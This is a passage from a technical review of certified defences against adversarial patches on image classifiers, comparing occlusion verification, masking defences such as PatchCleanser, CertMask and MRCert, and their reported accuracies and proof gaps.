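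The difficulty comes from the network's ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Each ReLU gives the solver two cases, so the number of combinations can double with each unit. For a 28-by-28 image, the layers that encode a single-colour occluder add 952 such units by the formulas above. The tool therefore splits the range of positions into smaller rectangles. If $a$ lies between 3 and 4, for example, the sign of every $a-i$ is fixed in advance, so many units have only one case left. In the experiments, splitting made proofs up to 8 times as fast and finding errors up to 24 times as fast. Checking the most likely wrong classes first gave a speedup of up to 5 times.

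### How far the solver got

The experiments used six fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, three trained to classify MNIST digits and three to classify German traffic signs. The table gives the average time per image, in seconds, for a 2-by-2 occluder of one fixed colour on a 32-core workstation. The direct encoding gives the solver the same problem without the extra layers.

| Network | Digits: *OccRob* | Digits: direct encoding | Signs: *OccRob* | Signs: direct encoding |
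|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 166 | 21 | 341 |
| Medium | 99 | 833 | 42 | 681 |
| Large | 199 | timed out | 103 | timed out |

A 2-by-2 square has only 729 whole-pixel positions on an MNIST image, and a computer can run such a small network on all of them in well under a second. Covering the positions between pixels as well takes a minute or more per image. At 99 seconds per image, the 10,000 MNIST test images would take 11 days.

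The tool also handles occluders whose pixels vary independently, but each pixel may change by only a limited amount. With 5-by-5 occluders and a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, it found errors on 22 of 30 digits for the medium network, which has 600 ReLUs. Proving robustness took 340 seconds on average, and 7% of the solver's queries timed out after 60 seconds. A change of 0.4 cannot turn a white pixel black, so these proofs do not cover black squares or arbitrary patches.

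*OccRob* states that occlusion checking is NP-complete for ReLU networks even if the occluder has a single colour. The printed proof shows that occlusion checking is a special case of a broader NP-complete problem. This does not establish the claim, because a special case can be much easier than the general problem. For instance, checking a fixed colour at whole-pixel positions takes one run of the network per location.

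Another easy case is a plain grey rectangle on a network with +1 or −1 units. Goyal and Dutta's method covers every shade. The number of tests it needs at each location is at most the number of units in the first hidden layer plus one. With 1,000 units and 961 locations, that is up to 962,000 runs. A digital grey has only 256 possible values, so trying them all would take 246,000 runs. The method therefore saves work only when the first layer is small or the grey value is continuous. It also keeps the rectangle on the pixel grid, and Goyal and Dutta illustrate it on a six-pixel image instead of testing it on a trained network.

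The largest network in the solver experiments has 1,300 ReLUs, which is tiny for an image classifier. The first layer alone of a typical ResNet for CIFAR-10 produces 64 maps of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 outputs, about 50 times as many. The encoding works with any classifier that the solver can handle, so faster solvers would make it usable on larger networks.

### Hiding the patch

Masking defences avoid reasoning about the patch's content. Let $x$ be a clean image, $x'$ the same image with a patch, and $M$ a mask that blackens a region containing the whole patch. The two images agree outside the patch, and both are black under the mask, so

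$$M\odot x'=M\odot x\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad f(M\odot x')=f(M\odot x)$$

When a mask covers the patch, the classifier gives the same answer whatever the patch contains, so a single run replaces all 2⁹⁶ versions of a 2-by-2 patch. A 5-by-5 sticker shifted by a fraction of a pixel touches at most 6 by 6 pixels, so masks designed for 6-by-6 patches hide it too.

However, the defender does not know where the patch is and has to try masks all over the image. Most of these masks leave part of the patch visible, and a proof has to hold even if the attacker controls the classifier's predictions for all of those masks.

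McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, used the agreement between neighbouring masks to detect an attack. For patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels on a 28-by-28 image, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Slide a 7-by-7 mask across the image one pixel at a time and classify each masked image. This gives a grid of 22 × 22 = 484 answers.
2. Look at every 3-by-3 block of neighbouring answers. If all nine agree, the block votes for that class. Otherwise it abstains. There are 20 × 20 = 400 blocks.
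3. If all the votes are for one class, output that class. If different blocks vote for different classes, raise an alarm.

The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so it can hide the whole patch from three positions in each direction, or nine in total. The classifier's predictions with the mask at these nine positions form a block that the attacker cannot influence. If all 400 blocks vote for "cat" on the clean image, at least one still does after any patch attack. If the attacker creates a vote for another class, the system raises an alarm. Otherwise it outputs "cat".

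The published description leaves a gap at the border. If every mask lies inside the image, only one mask position hides a patch in the corner, and only three hide a patch halfway along an edge. Nine mask positions hide the patch at only 400 of its 576 possible locations. Letting the masks extend two pixels past the border would provide nine positions for every location, but would require 26 × 26 = 676 runs. If the researchers' code did not do this, their certified accuracies may be too high.

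In the full version, a block drops the lowest of its nine confidence scores for a class and votes for that class if the average of the rest exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold trades accuracy on clean images against certified accuracy, the share of images that are both classified correctly and certified. On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, results ranged from 92.4% clean and 43.8% certified accuracy to 78.8% clean and 77.6% certified. An earlier certified defence by Chiang and colleagues had reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified. McCoyd and colleagues trained their networks on images with randomly placed masks and found the defence extremely ineffective without this training.

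### From an alarm to an answer

An attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer can still set off the alarm every time. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out in *PatchCleanser* that this may be enough to disable a driverless car with nobody to take over. Their defence always gives an answer instead of raising an alarm.

One round of masks is not enough for this. Suppose 35 of 36 masked images give "truck" and one gives "cat". The image might be a cat with a patch that only one mask hides, or it might be a clean truck that the network misreads under one mask. PatchCleanser uses a second round to tell these cases apart:

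1. Apply each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all of these two-mask answers match the minority answer, output it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, output the majority answer.

The set must contain, for every possible patch location, at least one mask that hides the whole patch. The defence is then certain to return the true class $y$ of an image $x$, whatever the patch, if the network classifies every doubly masked version of the clean image correctly:

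$$f(x\odot M_1\odot M_2)=y\quad\text{for all masks } M_1, M_2 \text{ in the set}$$

To see why, let $M^*$ be a mask that hides the patch. The condition includes the case where both masks are $M^*$, so the one-mask answer for $M^*$ must be $y$. If all the one-mask answers agree, they must therefore all be $y$.

If they disagree, any mask that gave a wrong minority answer fails the test in step 2, because adding $M^*$ as the second mask hides the patch and makes the classifier output $y$. If $y$ is itself a minority answer, $M^*$ passes the test, because the patch stays hidden whatever the second mask covers. If $y$ is the majority answer, every mask that gave a minority answer fails, and step 3 outputs $y$.

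Saha and colleagues describe a mask layout for a patch that covers 3% of a 224-by-224 photograph, or 39 by 39 pixels. The masks are 69 pixels wide and start 31 pixels apart, with six in each direction. A 39-pixel patch fits under a 69-pixel mask at 31 starting points in each direction, so every possible patch location falls entirely under at least one mask. The 36 single masks and their 630 pairs give 666 images to test, which cover about 34,600 patch locations, whatever the patch contains.

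Checking the two-mask condition is also an exhaustive search of a finite list. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is the share of test images that the underlying network classifies correctly under all 666 combinations of large black squares. A network that is more robust to occlusion therefore makes a better defence. But an image that fails the check may still be safe, because there may be no real patch that exploits the failure.

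On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues' defence, PatchCleanser, reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser works with any classifier. The best earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on clean images because they relied on networks whose features each depend on a small part of the image.

### Training for the worst pair of masks

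One bad pair of masks is enough to lose the certificate, so Saha and colleagues trained networks on harmful pairs. With 36 masks, their greedy search, Greedy Cutout, takes 36 + 35 = 71 runs per training image instead of 666. It can miss the worst pair because it fixes the worst single mask before looking for a second.

A faster version starts with nine masks of 100 by 100 pixels. Four of the smaller masks exactly cover each large one, so the search picks the worst large mask and then tests only the four small masks inside it. Two rounds take 26 runs. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, training with this version raised certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.1% to 82.0%.

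Saha and colleagues also trained ResNets on the worst pair of masks, found by searching all 666 combinations. The next table gives certified accuracy with 36 masks against patches covering 2.4% of the image. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Masks used in training | Runs per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 77.1% | 51.6% | 56.7% |
| Over the region that a saliency map marks as important | 4 | 79.6% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
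| Greedy search, two mask sizes | 26 | 84.3% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| Greedy search, one mask size | 71 | 84.9% | 61.8% | 69.5% |
| All combinations | 666 | 85.1% | 62.5% | 69.3% |

The full search gained almost nothing over 71 runs, which supports using searches that need less compute in training, even where evaluation needs an exact one. Saliency maps again predicted harmful locations poorly. But no training can help with some images, because two masks can hide the entire object.

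### One round with many more masks

Lyu and colleagues tried to do without the second round. Their defence, CertMask, places the masks so that every possible patch lies fully under at least $k$ of them. In one dimension, a mask that starts at $t$ and has width $M$ hides a patch of width $p$ centred at $C$ exactly when

$$t+\tfrac{p}{2}\ \le\ C\ \le\ t+M-\tfrac{p}{2}$$

Each mask therefore takes care of a stretch of patch centres of length $M-p$. Laying these stretches end to end covers a line of length $L$ with $\lceil L/(M-p)\rceil$ masks. To cover every patch $k=m\times n$ times on an $L$-by-$L$ image, CertMask moves the masks closer together, by a factor of $m$ in one direction and $n$ in the other. The number of masks is

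$$\left\lceil\frac{mL}{M-p}\right\rceil\left\lceil\frac{nL}{M-p}\right\rceil$$

CertMask runs the classifier once on each masked image. If all the predictions agree, it outputs that class. If they disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, it outputs that class, because those predictions presumably come from the $k$ masks that hide the patch. Otherwise it outputs the majority class.

The main experiments used $k=3\times2=6$. The table compares certified accuracy for a vision transformer on ImageNet, with mask counts from the formula above for patches 23, 32 and 39 pixels wide.

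| Patch area | CertMask | PatchCleanser | Masks in CertMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.6% | 66.4% | 3,750 |
| 2% | 75.5% | 62.1% | 1,176 |
| 3% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 1,080 |

On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, the figures were 96.4% and 89.1%. Accuracy on clean images was about the same for both defences.

Lyu and colleagues say CertMask needs much less computation than PatchCleanser, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks and PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number. But CertMask uses many more masks. With a 2% patch, it runs the classifier 1,176 times for every image, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks runs it 36 times when the answers agree and at most 666 times when they don't. Lyu and colleagues report no running times. Larger masks would reduce the number of runs but hide more of the object. With masks 120 pixels wide, about 50 are enough, but certified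 accuracy falls to about 62%.

The guarantee has a more serious problem. Lyu and colleagues prove that their masks cover every patch often enough, but not that the voting rule then returns the right class. Suppose a patched cat image has 1,176 masked versions. The network classifies the six versions that hide the patch as "cat". It also classifies a seventh, where a thin strip of the patch is still visible, as "cat", and the other 1,169 as "truck". "Cat" has seven votes instead of six, so the rule falls back on the majority and outputs "truck".

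The results also suggest that CertMask's certification check is weaker than PatchCleanser's. In one version, Lyu and colleagues repeated the same set of masks six times instead of shifting them. For the transformer and a 3% patch, certified accuracy was 78.6%, the same as with a single set. This would be expected if the check only tests whether the network classifies the clean image correctly under each single mask. Passing that check is much easier than passing 666 combinations, and it does not rule out the failure above. CertMask's lead of 13.4 points at a 2% patch should therefore not count as an improvement in guaranteed robustness unless someone proves that the rule works.

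### Images that may already carry a patch

These certificates start from a clean test image with a known label. A deployed system may receive images that already have a patch, and its operator may want to know which answers to trust. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that PatchCleanser's check cannot identify them. If the clean image has a certificate and a patch changes the network's answer, the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer. The masked answers then cannot all match the network's answer on the patched image, so the check fails.

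MRCert applies up to four masks to an image at once. If an image looks attacked, it searches for one mask under which the prediction stays the same no matter where three more masks are placed. If it finds one, it certifies that this prediction matches the network's prediction for the clean image, provided the image contains at most one patch of the expected size.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-by-16 patches. Among the attacked images that the undefended network got wrong, MRCert gave a correct, certified answer for 35.1%. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. MRCert's extra masks lower its certified accuracy on clean images, which was 57.8%, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE. With 32-by-32 patches, the gap was wider, with MRCert at 39.5% and PatchCURE at 53.4%. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with MRCert took 34 hours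 on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. PatchCleanser takes 38 to 40 hours.

### Defended and undefended classifiers

A masking certificate applies to the whole procedure of masking, classifying and voting, not to the network alone, which is what Clarysse and colleagues measured with their grid search. The attack by Zhou and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. The transformer alone correctly classified 14.6% of the images with 16-by-16 patches and none of those with 32-by-32 patches. Using the same network, PatchCURE correctly classified 67.6% and 62.2%, and MRCert 62.4% and 49.0%.

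An evaluator can also run a grid search on a defended classifier by treating the defense and the underlying model as one classifier. PatchCleanser with 36 masks would need at least 36 model runs for each of the 961 locations of a 2-by-2 square, or about 35,000 runs per image. A certificate can make this search unnecessary because it covers every possible patch content, including black. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer has a certified accuracy of 94.3% against patches covering 0.4% of the image, about the area of a 2-by-2 square, so its robust error for black squares of that size is at most 5.7%.

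This bound holds for squares that the attacker adds after the image is enlarged from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, where a 2-by-2 square of original pixels corresponds to a 14-by-14 block. If the attacker instead blackens pixels in the original image, the enlargement blends them into their neighbours. The change then spreads beyond the 14-by-14 block, and a mask designed for that block may not hide all of it.
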